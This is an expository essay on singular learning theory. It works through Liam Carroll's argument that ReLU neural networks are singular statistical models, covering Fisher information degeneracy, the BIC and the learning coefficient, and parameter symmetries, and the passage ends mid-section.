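# Liam Carroll's argument that neural networks are singular statistical models

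## What a regular model is, and where the BIC depends on it

In "DSLT 3. Neural Networks are Singular" (2023), Liam Carroll argues that neural networks break the assumptions of classical statistics because one can often change a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. Carroll, an AI safety researcher, finished a master's in mathematics at the University of Melbourne in 2021 with a thesis under Daniel Murfet, according to his Gradient Institute staff profile, *Liam Carroll*. The post belongs to his 2023 sequence Distilling Singular Learning Theory, which he says on his website's page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* he wrote to put the thesis into "a more palatable format". The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory. Carroll says that Watanabe has proved the core theorems over some twenty years, but that their implications for modern deep learning are still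 speculative.

These assumptions underlie a common method for choosing between statistical models. Fit alone is not enough to choose between a simple model and a complicated one, since the complicated one nearly always fits better. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for parameters. It takes n times the model's best average loss on n data points, adds (D/2) log n for a model with D parameters, and selects the model with the lowest total. (All logarithms here are natural.) This penalty is sensible if every parameter has its own effect on the model's predictions near the best fit, and models with this property are called "regular".

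### The model, the truth and the loss

A model, in the statistician's sense, is a whole family of probability distributions p(y|x,w), one for each setting w of the D parameters. The truth is the single distribution that generated the data. In regression with Gaussian noise, the model at w predicts the output f(x,w) for the input x, and the observed y scatters around that prediction with standard deviation 1:

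p(y|x,w) = (2π)^(−1/2) exp(−½ (y − f(x,w))²)

Carroll takes f to be a small neural network with two inputs, one output and d hidden nodes:

f(x,w) = c + Σᵢ qᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to d

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden node has two incoming weights (the vector wᵢ), a bias bᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ. Including the constant c, a network with d hidden nodes has D = 4d + 1 parameters, so one with three hidden nodes has 13. A node with non-zero incoming weights outputs zero on one side of a line in the input plane, called its activation boundary, so the graph of f consists of flat pieces joined along these lines.

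Inputs arrive with some density ρ(x). (Carroll writes q for this density and also for the outgoing weights.) The loss K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model at w, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. If the truth is also a regression with unit noise around some function f₀, the divergence reduces to half the mean squared difference between the two functions:

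K(w) = ½ ∫ (f(x,w) − f₀(x))² ρ(x) dx

K is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model reproduces the truth on the inputs that occur. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the true parameter set W₀. Carroll assumes that W₀ is not empty, so the model can represent the truth perfectly. He concedes that this is unrealistic, but Watanabe's theory also covers many cases in which even the best parameters only approximate the truth.

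We cannot compute K from data because it depends on the unknown f₀. We can instead compute the average loss on the sample, Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w), which for this model is half the mean squared error plus ½ log 2π. As n grows, Lₙ(w) approaches K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w.

A Bayesian starts with a prior density φ(w) over the parameters and updates it on the data to get the posterior:

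posterior(w) = φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)) dw

The free energy is Fₙ = −log Zₙ. Restricting the integral Zₙ to a region of parameter space gives the free energy of that region, and regions with lower free energy hold more posterior probability. The BIC approximates the free energy over the whole space, so whether it is right depends on how one evaluates this integral.

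### Two conditions, and a test for the second

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the standard definition. A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and if its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter. The Fisher information matrix is a D by D table of how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Writing ∂ⱼ for the derivative with respect to the j-th of the D parameters, its entries are

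Iⱼₖ(w) = ∫∫ (∂ⱼ log p)(∂ₖ log p) p(y|x,w) ρ(x) dy dx

The truth appears nowhere in this formula. Regularity is a property of the model alone, given the inputs.

For regression the matrix simplifies. The derivative ∂ⱼ log p equals (y − f) ∂ⱼf, and (y − f)² averages to 1 under the model, which leaves

Iⱼₖ(w) = ∫ ∂ⱼf(x,w) ∂ₖf(x,w) ρ(x) dx

Now move the parameters a little in some direction v. The matrix assigns to that direction the number

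vᵀ I(w) v = ∫ (Σⱼ vⱼ ∂ⱼf(x,w))² ρ(x) dx

An integral of a square cannot be negative, so the matrix fails to be positive definite only when this number is zero for some non-zero v. That happens exactly when Σⱼ vⱼ ∂ⱼf(x,w) = 0 at essentially every input x that can occur. So in regression the Fisher information matrix is degenerate (has determinant zero) exactly when the derivatives of f with respect to the parameters, taken as functions of x, are linearly dependent. Carroll states this test in his sequence and leaves the proof to his thesis. He also uses it to show that ReLU networks are singular.

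Two straight-line models, neither of them Carroll's, illustrate the test with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1]. For f = ax + b, the derivatives with respect to a and b are x and 1. Neither is a multiple of the other, and the matrix has 1/3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 1/3. For f = (a + b)x, both derivatives are x, so all four entries are 1/3 and the determinant is zero. This happens because moving the parameters in the direction v = (1, −1), which raises a and lowers b by the same amount, leaves the function unchanged.

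Watanabe calls a model "singular" if it violates either condition for regularity, but a degenerate Fisher information matrix is the more serious failure. If only the first condition fails, the same distribution occurs at several separate parameters, but the matrix is invertible at each. Carroll pointed out in reply to a reader that the model then has the same complexity at each of these parameters as a regular model, and that one can study any of them by itself. From here on, "singular" means a model whose Fisher information matrix is degenerate at some parameter, which Carroll calls "strictly singular".

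### Deriving the BIC

Let ŵ be the parameter with the lowest loss on the data. The gradient of Lₙ is zero there, so the Taylor expansion starts with a constant and a quadratic term:

Lₙ(w) = Lₙ(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ J (w − ŵ) + higher-order terms

J is the matrix of second derivatives of Lₙ at ŵ. For large n, it approaches the matrix of second derivatives of K at a true parameter. Differentiating the formula for K twice gives ∫ ∂ⱼf ∂ₖf ρ dx plus a term containing the factor f − f₀, which is zero at a true parameter. The remaining integral gives the Fisher information matrix I, so J ≈ I.

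Put this into Zₙ, drop the higher-order terms, and treat the prior as constant near ŵ, since for large n only a small neighbourhood contributes:

Zₙ ≈ exp(−n Lₙ(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) ∫ exp(−(n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀ I (w − ŵ)) dw

The integral is Gaussian. Rotate the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of I, and it splits into D one-dimensional integrals. A direction with eigenvalue μ contributes √(2π/(nμ)). Multiplying all D of them gives

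(2π)^(D/2) n^(−D/2) (det I)^(−1/2)

and minus the logarithm of the whole expression is

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (D/2) log n − log φ(ŵ) − (D/2) log 2π + ½ log det I

Carroll's version omits the logarithm in front of the determinant, but this slip doesn't affect what follows. The last three terms stay the same size as n grows, and dropping them leaves the BIC, n Lₙ(ŵ) + (D/2) log n. The penalty (D/2) log n arises because the posterior narrows at the rate 1/√n in each of D directions, so each direction contributes a factor of n^(−1/2).

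Carroll applies the criterion to polynomials, which are regular. For example, the derivatives of a cubic with respect to its coefficients are 1, x, x² and x³, which are linearly independent. He draws 61 points from y = x² plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15, for x between −1 and 1, and fits four polynomials by least squares. The penalties in the table are calculated from the parameter counts, and the losses and BIC values are Carroll's.

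| Polynomial | Parameters D | Best loss | (D/2) log 61 | BIC in Carroll's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 0.9668 | 4.11 | 63.09 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.9283 | 6.17 | 62.80 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.9280 | 8.22 | 64.83 |
| Degree 15 | 16 | 0.9243 | 32.89 | 87.22 |

The quadratic has the lowest total, as it should. Carroll's results table lists the parameter counts as 1, 2, 3 and 15, each of which is one too low. His first three BIC values use the correct counts, but the fourth, 87.22, uses 15 parameters instead of 16. The correct value is 61 × 0.9243 + 32.89 = 89.27, which doesn't change the ranking.

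The quadratic beats the straight line by only 0.29 because the losses are calculated for noise of standard deviation 1, while the noise in the data has standard deviation 0.15. Going from linear to quadratic lowers the total loss by 2.35 and raises the penalty by 2.06. With the correct noise level, the loss would fall by roughly 104, about 44 times as much, while the penalty would still rise by 2.06.

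### The step that fails

If the determinant of I is zero, at least one eigenvalue μ is zero, and the factor √(2π/(nμ)) for that direction is infinite. The true Zₙ is still finite. The approximation fails because it keeps only the quadratic term, which is absent in that direction. How fast the posterior narrows there depends on the higher-order terms that the derivation dropped, so there is no longer any reason to expect the rate 1/√n. Carroll's supervisor, Murfet, had already warned with Wei and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), that "dividing" by the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix J above) is not appropriate for neural networks.

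Carroll's example of the losses K(w) = w² and K(w) = w⁴ shows the size of the error with only one parameter. If the true function is f₀ = 0, the regression models f = √2·w and f = √2·w², both constant in the input, produce these losses. In the second model, the derivative of f with respect to w is 2√2·w, which is zero at w = 0, so the one-by-one Fisher matrix is also zero there.

With a flat prior, and ignoring the random difference between Lₙ and its limit, the integral of exp(−nw²) for K = w² is √(π/n). Minus its logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant, which agrees with the BIC for D = 1. For K = w⁴, substituting u = n^(1/4) w turns the integral of exp(−nw⁴) into n^(−1/4) times a constant, about 1.81. Minus its logarithm is ¼ log n plus a constant. At n = 10,000, the log n terms are 4.61 for w² and 2.30 for w⁴, while the BIC penalty is 4.61 in both cases. The integrals are 0.0177 for w² and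 0.181 for w⁴, so about ten times as much prior weight remains for w⁴ after accounting for the data.

The error is proportional to log n, so it grows with more data. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) make the general point about model selection that when Fisher matrices may not be invertible, the BIC's penalty generally does not match how the marginal likelihood (another name for Zₙ) behaves in large samples.

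### The learning coefficient

The fix is to replace D/2 with a number that describes how the loss behaves near its minimum, whatever its shape. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the region of parameters where K(w) < ε. When K = w², this region is the interval |w| < ε^(1/2), which has length 2ε^(1/2). When K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2 respectively. When K is a sum of D squares, the region is a ball of radius ε^(1/2) in D dimensions, and its volume scales as ε^(D/2).

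As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Carroll calls it the "real log canonical threshold", or RLCT, a name from algebraic geometry. λ equals ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and D/2 for a regular model whose prior is positive at the true parameter. An informal argument links λ to the free energy. After n data points, the posterior puts little weight on parameters whose loss is much above 1/n, so Zₙ is roughly V(1/n), apart from the factor for the best achievable loss. V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ), so it contributes about λ log n to the free energy, −log Zₙ.

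A simpler way to find λ would be to replace D with the rank of the Fisher matrix, which counts the directions in which the model responds, but this works only sometimes. It works if K = w₁² in a model with two parameters, where w₂ has no effect, the rank is 1, and λ = ½ as for a one-parameter model. Carroll's counterexample is K = ½w₁²w₂². At the origin every second derivative is zero, so the rank is 0 and the penalty would be zero. But moving both parameters away from zero changes the loss, and the actual value is λ = ½.

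That example also needs a correction to the scaling rule as Carroll states it, with V(ε) proportional to ε^λ. The low-loss region is a cross with long thin arms, and its area shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε). Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the full rule, in which V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1). Here m is a whole number called the multiplicity (in this example, 2), not to be confused with a count of nodes. Watanabe's theorem for the free energy then has the form

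Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded in probability

where w₀ is any optimal parameter. The leading penalty is λ log n, and for a regular model it reduces to that of the BIC.

For a prior that is positive on the true parameters, λ is at most D/2, so in this leading term the BIC can penalize a singular model too much but never too little. The condition on the prior matters because Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice built from the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero exactly where that determinant is zero, and with it λ is at least D/2.

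Computing λ is usually hard. Watanabe's method uses Hironaka's theorem that, after a suitable change of coordinates, an analytic K is locally a product of powers of the coordinates. One can then read λ off the exponents. In the 2012 paper, he works through the loss K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network with three parameters, and finds λ = ¾. The BIC would use 3/2, giving a penalty of 13.8 at n = 10,000 instead of the correct 6.9. Requiring K to be analytic, meaning that it has a convergent power series around every point, is a real restriction because the ReLU has a corner at zero. Carroll thinks it likely that the results extend to non-analytic losses under suitable conditions, though this is a conjecture.

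There is also a practical problem, because λ depends on the truth, which the statistician is trying to find. Drton and Plummer call this a paradox of circular reasoning. Watanabe avoids it with the Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion (WBIC), which averages n Lₙ(w) over a posterior flattened by raising the likelihood to the power 1/log n. Computing the WBIC requires only the data, the model and the prior, and Watanabe proves that it matches n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n to leading order. Carroll uses the name WBIC for this formula, which can't be computed from a data set alone because λ is unknown. In Watanabe's usage, the formula describes how the free energy behaves, and the WBIC is a way to estimate the free energy. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) also distinguishes the two, listing λ log n plus the fitted loss as the "asymptotic free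 energy" next to the WBIC.

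## Showing that a ReLU network's Fisher information matrix is degenerate

A regression model is singular if the derivatives of f with respect to its parameters are linearly dependent, as functions of the input, at some parameter. In a ReLU network they are dependent at every parameter. The reason is that ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any α > 0. If one multiplies a node's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weight by α, the changes cancel:

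(q/α) ReLU(αw·x + αb) = q ReLU(w·x + b)

Each hidden node has its own α, so there are d independent ways of moving the parameters continuously without changing the function.

### A network with two parameters

Carroll works this out for a network with one input, one hidden node and no biases, f(x) = q ReLU(wx). The truth is f₀(x) = θ₀ ReLU(x) with θ₀ > 0, and the inputs are uniform on [−√3, √3]. For w ≥ 0 the difference f − f₀ is (wq − θ₀) ReLU(x), and ReLU(x)² averages ½ over these inputs, so

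K(w,q) = ¼ (wq − θ₀)²

Carroll leaves out the factor ¼, which doesn't affect the argument, and the matrices below follow his scaling. The loss is zero on the branch of the hyperbola wq = θ₀ where w > 0. (On the other branch w is negative, so the node responds to negative inputs and computes the wrong function.) In a plot of K, the zero-loss branch is the floor of a curved valley.

For θ₀ = 1, the points on the floor are (α, 1/α), and the matrix of second derivatives of K there has the rows

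(2/α², 2) and (2, 2α²)

The second row is α² times the first, so the determinant is zero. At α = 2, for instance, the rows are (½, 2) and (2, 8). The loss has no curvature in the direction (α, −1/α), which is tangent to the hyperbola.

Carroll says that the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every parameter in this example, but his calculation covers only the true ones, since the Hessian of K equals the Fisher matrix only there. The rest takes one more step. For w > 0 the derivatives of f are q ReLU(x) with respect to w and w ReLU(x) with respect to q. These are proportional whatever w and q are, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate on and off the valley floor. (The same holds for w < 0, with ReLU(−x) in place of ReLU(x).)

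The Hessian can differ from the Fisher matrix away from the true parameters. At w = q = 2, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 8, so its determinant is zero. Carroll's formula for the Hessian gives the rows (8, 14) and (14, 8), with determinant −132. Along the straight line (2 + t, 2 − t), the product wq is 4 − t², so the function changes only at second order in t. The Fisher matrix reflects only first-order changes, so it assigns this direction zero. The loss along the line is (3 − t²)² = 9 − 6t² + t⁴, which has curvature at t = 0 because f differs from f₀ there and a second-order change in f brings it closer to f₀. Testing for degeneracy with the Hessian at a parameter that is not a true one can therefore give the wrong answer.

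### The general proof

For the network with two inputs and d hidden nodes, Carroll proves that every node i satisfies

(wᵢ₁ ∂/∂wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ ∂/∂wᵢ₂ + bᵢ ∂/∂bᵢ − qᵢ ∂/∂qᵢ) f = 0

Write aᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for the input to the ReLU, and 1[aᵢ > 0] for the function that is 1 where the node is active and 0 elsewhere. The four derivatives are

∂f/∂wᵢ₁ = qᵢ x₁ 1[aᵢ > 0]

∂f/∂wᵢ₂ = qᵢ x₂ 1[aᵢ > 0]

∂f/∂bᵢ = qᵢ 1[aᵢ > 0]

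∂f/∂qᵢ = ReLU(aᵢ) = aᵢ 1[aᵢ > 0]

Multiplying the first three derivatives by wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂ and bᵢ and adding them gives qᵢ (wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + bᵢ) 1[aᵢ > 0], which equals qᵢ aᵢ 1[aᵢ > 0]. Subtracting qᵢ times the fourth leaves zero. The calculation fails only on the activation boundary, where the ReLU has no derivative. This boundary is a line, so it has probability zero when the inputs have a density. The identity is the differential form of the scaling symmetry, meaning that f does not change to first order as α moves away from 1.

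If at least one of wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂, bᵢ and qᵢ is non-zero, this is a linear dependence among the derivatives, so the Fisher matrix is degenerate. Carroll's proof skips the case where all four are zero and the identity reduces to 0 = 0, but the matrix is degenerate there too. Changing wᵢ or bᵢ doesn't change f because qᵢ is zero, and changing qᵢ doesn't change f because the node outputs zero. All four derivatives are therefore zero, which makes them linearly dependent. The remaining case is wᵢ = 0 and bᵢ = 0 but qᵢ ≠ 0. The ReLU is then at its corner for every input, so the derivatives with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ don't exist. Under the usual convention that the ReLU has slope zero at its corner, the matrix is degenerate in this case as well.

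Murfet and colleagues prove the same identity for any hidden node in a feedforward ReLU network of any depth, with a sum over all the node's outgoing weights in place of the single term in qᵢ. The incoming and outgoing sums are equal because, by the chain rule, both give the first-order effect on f of scaling up the node's output. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every parameter except possibly the one where every weight and bias at the hidden nodes is zero.

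### How many directions are left

The proof gives one relation for each of the d nodes, and these relations are independent because they involve different parameters. The function therefore changes to first order along at most 3d + 1 of the 4d + 1 independent directions in parameter space. Carroll does not take the count further, but the number is exactly 3d + 1 if every incoming weight vector and outgoing weight is nonzero and the activation boundaries are distinct lines that cross the region where inputs occur.

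To prove this, take any direction in which f does not change to first order. Let its components be vᵢ for the incoming weights of node i, βᵢ for the bias, γᵢ for the outgoing weight and κ for the constant c. Then, at essentially every input,

κ + Σᵢ 1[aᵢ > 0] gᵢ(x) = 0, where gᵢ(x) = qᵢ(vᵢ·x + βᵢ) + γᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Crossing the boundary of node i at a point that lies on no other boundary switches only the term gᵢ on or off. The total is zero on both sides, so gᵢ must be zero everywhere. Then (vᵢ, βᵢ) equals −γᵢ/qᵢ times (wᵢ, bᵢ), which is a movement along the scaling symmetry of node i. Once every gᵢ is zero, κ is also zero. The scaling directions are therefore the only ones in which f stays the same to first order. In a network with three hidden nodes, removing the three scaling directions leaves 10 of the 13 parameter dimensions.

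Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) study this number for general architectures in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. Their first example has one input, two hidden nodes and 7 parameters. At some parameters the function has two bend points, two slopes and a vertical offset, which makes 5 dimensions, consistent with losing one per hidden node. At others there are only 2 dimensions, because the example also applies a ReLU to the output, which flattens everything except one bend and one slope. The rank can thus vary from one region of parameter space to another. It can also vary in Carroll's networks, where a node that is inactive on all the inputs loses all four of its dimensions.

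When the truth needs all d nodes, the BIC is easy to repair. One can absorb the size of each outgoing weight into the node's incoming weights and bias, since q ReLU(w·x + b) equals ReLU(|q|w·x + |q|b) times the sign of q. This removes a surplus scaling coordinate from each node, leaving three continuous parameters instead of four. The reduced model is regular near the truth, with an invertible Fisher matrix at the truth, and its penalty is ((3d + 1)/2) log n. With three nodes and n = 10,000, the penalty falls from 59.9 to 46.1.

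An experiment by Murfet and colleagues seems to contradict this. They used a model with five hidden nodes and a true function that also needs five. The true function's boundaries are distinct lines that cross the input square, so the count above gives a learning coefficient of 16/2 = 8. They estimated 0.56 by sampling and concluded that K does not behave like a quadratic near W₀. But the proof above shows that K is quadratic to leading order in the 16 remaining directions. The constant c alone contributes ½ to the learning coefficient, so their estimate would leave 0.06 for everything else in the function.

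The likely explanation is that the experiment was too far from the large-n limit. The method samples from a posterior with the likelihood raised to a small power, here around 0.1, so the 1,000 data points counted for about 100. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the best constant function has a loss of about 0.066 against this truth, which lowers its log posterior by only 6.7. Fitting the five folds means constraining 15 more directions, which carries a penalty of about (15/2) log 100 ≈ 35, and more under the experiment's very wide prior. Most of the samples were probably nearly constant functions, for which only c matters and the right answer is close to ½.

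### Degeneracy that cannot be removed

When θ₀ = 0 in the two-parameter example, the true function is zero everywhere, the loss is K = ¼w²q², and W₀ consists of the two axes, where w = 0 or q = 0. Up to a constant factor, this network's loss is the one used earlier as the counterexample to counting by rank.

The Fisher matrix has rank 1 on either axis away from the origin, as it does on the hyperbola. But the axes cross at the origin, and no choice of coordinates turns two crossing lines into one smooth curve. Parameters with K < ε satisfy |wq| < 2√ε, so the low-loss strip around each axis has half-width 2√ε/r at distance r from the origin. Because the strip widens towards the crossing, integrating its width gives the area of the low-loss region an extra logarithmic factor. The penalty is then ½ log n − log log n, which is 2.38 at n = 10,000, compared with 4.61 for the hyperbola and 9.21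 for the BIC with two parameters.

The essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* introduces effective dimension with a count of this kind. In its example, a one-dimensional valley in a ten-dimensional parameter space leaves 9 effective parameters, and the intersection of two such valleys leaves 8, since one can move in two directions without changing the function. This count is only an informal introduction, and the learning coefficient gives a different number. If the loss near the intersection is w₁²w₂² plus the squares of the other eight parameters, then λ = ½ + 4, and the effective dimension 2λ is 9, the same as in a single valley. The intersection adds only the smaller log log n term.

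Whether the free directions can be removed depends on the true distribution. If θ₀ > 0, the network needs its one node to model that distribution. If θ₀ = 0, the node is unnecessary, and its parameters can be set in more than one way so that it has no effect.

### How far the proof depends on ReLU

A reader asked under the post how much of the argument depends on the ReLU, since a sigmoid or tanh network ought to be singular too. Carroll replied that the exact form of W₀ depends heavily on the ReLU but the general phenomenon does not. He said that tanh networks are singular, and so are deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity. He thinks the better intuition is that the model's layered structure makes it singular.

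Carroll mentions in the post that degenerate nodes also give a degenerate Fisher matrix, and leaves the proof to his readers. He is right, and the proof is short. In any one-hidden-layer network with a differentiable activation function, the derivatives with respect to wᵢ and bᵢ contain the factor qᵢ. They vanish where qᵢ = 0, so the matrix is degenerate there. Every such network is therefore singular in the sense used here. The reader had suggested the permutation of hidden nodes as an intuitive explanation. This explains the degeneracy only where two nodes have the same incoming weights and bias, which makes the derivatives with respect to their outgoing weights identical. Elsewhere, a permutation gives a separate parameter and does not make the matrix degenerate.

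What the ReLU adds is degeneracy everywhere. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, determined where the matrix is degenerate for one hidden layer of logistic units, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), when the input density is continuous and positive everywhere. It happens if and only if

- some unit's incoming weights are all zero,
- some unit's outgoing weights are all zero, or
- two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

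In each case, one can delete a unit or merge two without changing the function. The hard part of the proof is showing that the derivatives are otherwise linearly independent. Fukumizu extends the derivatives to complex inputs, where each logistic unit has poles at positions fixed by its weights and bias. Units that meet none of the three conditions have poles in different places, so their terms cannot cancel, and every coefficient in any linear relation between them must be zero. He only sketches this argument and cites a 1996 paper for the full proof. The theorem also holds for tanh, because tanh(z) is twice the logistic function of 2z, minus 1, and the change of parameters is linear and invertible.

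This difference matters in practice. Fukumizu's method for choosing training inputs inverts the Fisher matrix, so he kept the matrix invertible by removing redundant units during training. This would not be enough in a ReLU network, because d scaling relations remain after every redundant unit has been removed. If representing the truth requires every unit of a tanh network, the BIC's penalty is correct without adjustment. Grigsby and colleagues report from earlier work that the function then determines the parameters up to a finite group of sign changes and permutations. W₀ is therefore a finite set of points, and the Fisher matrix is invertible at each.

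Carroll also answered the reader by saying that a network can be "nearly singular". The Swish function, z/(1 + e^(−βz)), approaches the ReLU as β grows but lacks its scaling symmetry. Carroll argued that for large enough β the two are indistinguishable on a computer, so the posterior and the training dynamics must be practically the same, though he conceded that precise statements of this had not been explored much. The reader was not sure what "nearly singular" would mean, and warned that loosely describing posteriors as roughly Gaussian had led people to keep using bad approximations for a long time.

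We can make the idea precise in the two-parameter example by replacing the ReLU with Swish and setting w = q = 1. The Fisher matrix is then invertible, but for large β its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.14/β³, in almost exactly the old scaling direction. For β = 100, a value that Murfet and colleagues used in their experiments, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The posterior starts to narrow along a direction with eigenvalue μ only when n is around 1/μ, which here is about seven million. The network behaves as if it had one parameter when n is smaller than this, and two when n is much larger. Carroll's claim therefore holds for a given amount of data, but the learning coefficient, which describes the limit of large n, jumps from ½ to 1 as soon as Swish replaces the ReLU.

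Large modern networks have other exact symmetries, whatever their activation function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. In a linear network with h hidden nodes, one can multiply the first layer's weights by any invertible h by h matrix and the second layer's by its inverse. Normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights before them. In a transformer, each attention head (a component that weighs the parts of the input against one another) uses its query and key matrices only through their product, so one can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and adjust the other to keep the product the same. If each has 64 linearly independent columns, this gives 64² = 4,096 free directions per head at every such parameter. These directions are removable, like the scaling of a ReLU node.

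Some neural networks are not degenerate everywhere, and tanh networks are not the only examples. Kohn reports in *Neuromanifolds* that, for fully connected networks with a generic polynomial activation of high degree, a typical function comes from only finitely many parameter settings, and the rank drops only at exceptional functions that come from infinitely many. For convolutional networks with such an activation and no constant term in the polynomial, the rank can drop only where the network computes the zero function.

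## Finding every parameter that computes the same function

Scaling accounts for only some of the true parameters. The full set, W₀, contains every w for which f(x,w) equals f₀(x) at every input, and Carroll finds all of it for his networks with two inputs and one hidden layer. The post sketches the proofs, which are in chapter 4 of his 2021 thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*.

The graph of such a network can fold only along activation boundaries, so two networks that compute the same function fold along the same lines. Carroll first compares these lines, then the slopes and heights on either side of each one.

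### Matching the folds

Let the truth be a network with m hidden nodes, with a superscript 0 marking its parameters:

f₀(x) = c⁰ + Σⱼ qⱼ⁰ ReLU(wⱼ⁰·x + bⱼ⁰), with j running from 1 to m

Carroll assumes that no smaller network computes f₀ and that no two nodes of the true network share a boundary. The second assumption excludes some simple functions, such as |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), which needs two nodes with the same boundary, x₁ = 0. If the boundaries are distinct and no node is degenerate, the first assumption follows, because every fold line needs at least one node.

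When the model has the same number of nodes as the truth (d = m), the proof goes as follows.

1. The truth folds along exactly m lines (Lemma 4.1 of the thesis). The model has only m nodes, so each must supply one of the lines. This pairs node i of the model with node σ(i) of the truth, where σ is a permutation (Lemma 4.2).
2. Two nodes have the same boundary exactly when the weights and bias of one are a non-zero multiple of those of the other (Lemma 4.3). So (wᵢ, bᵢ) is either αᵢ or −αᵢ times the truth's (w⁰, b⁰) for the paired node, with αᵢ > 0. With the minus sign, the model's node is active on the opposite side of the line.
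3. Going from the inactive to the active side of the truth's node changes the gradient of f₀ by q⁰w⁰. The same crossing changes the gradient of the model by qᵢαᵢw⁰. This holds for either sign, because a reversed node has the opposite weight vector but switches off at the crossing instead of on. The changes must agree, so αᵢ = q⁰/qᵢ, and qᵢ has the same sign as q⁰ (Lemma 4.4).
4. The two functions now have identical folds, so their difference is a single plane. Lemma 4.5 gives the condition for this plane to be zero, which restricts the nodes that can have the minus sign.

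Theorem 4.7 concludes that W₀ contains only what these steps allow: rescaling each node, permuting the nodes, and reversing certain sets of them.

### Reversing the active side

The condition in step 4 follows from the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. Suppose that we reverse the nodes in a set E. Each replacement of ReLU(z) by ReLU(−z) leaves behind a term qⱼ⁰(wⱼ⁰·x + bⱼ⁰). The network can absorb a constant into c, but it has nowhere to put a slope, so the slopes must cancel:

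Σ qⱼ⁰wⱼ⁰ = 0 and c = c⁰ + Σ qⱼ⁰bⱼ⁰, with both sums over E

Carroll calls the first condition "weight annihilation". His example has one input and the true function f₀(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2. The weights 1 and −1 sum to zero and the biases sum to −2, so we can reverse the signs of both nodes' weights and biases without changing the function if the constant c drops from 2 to 0. The result is ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1). Both formulas equal 2 between −1 and 1, where the original nodes are inactive and the reversed nodes are active with slopes that cancel. At x = 3, both give 4.

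Other authors have reached the same classification independently. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, prove that only permutation and scaling remain if all boundaries are distinct and no non-empty set of nodes has weighted inputs Σ qⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) that add up to a constant. This is the same as requiring that no set satisfies weight annihilation. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports the theorem with only the condition on boundaries, which is not enough. A counterexample from the paper itself is

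ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

where each side has three distinct boundaries. Petzka and colleagues also cover functions like |x₁| that Carroll excludes. They rewrite two nodes facing opposite ways on one line as a single ReLU node plus a linear function.

The exception is easy to overlook. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, uses it to refute a lemma from Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. The counterexample is

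ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

The three-node network meets the lemma's conditions, yet reversing all three nodes and changing the constant to −10 gives the same function. Carroll's formula gives this constant because the biases sum to −4. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs, the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z is the only source of symmetries beyond permuting, rescaling, merging and deleting nodes.

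### Discrete copies and the Fisher matrix

Permuting the nodes gives d! copies of each true parameter. If the boundaries are distinct, these copies are separate and do not make the Fisher matrix degenerate.

Two identical nodes do make it degenerate in several directions. One can increase one outgoing weight and decrease the other by the same amount, or shift the incoming weights in opposite directions so that the first-order effects cancel. When both outgoing weights are non-zero, the two nodes' eight parameters change the function to first order in only three independent ways, compared with six for two nodes with separate boundaries.

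Carroll suspects that orientation reversal, apart from scaling, adds no degeneracy to the Fisher matrix, though he says he has not been able to prove it. The rank count for ReLU networks confirms this. Reversing a node moves no boundary and makes no weight zero, so the rank stays at 3d + 1 and the learning coefficient stays at (3d + 1)/2. Any difference in posterior probability between the original and reversed versions must therefore come from terms in the free energy that stay bounded as n grows.

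### Counting the pieces in one example

Carroll's first example of a network in the post has four nodes, with boundaries at x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±1:

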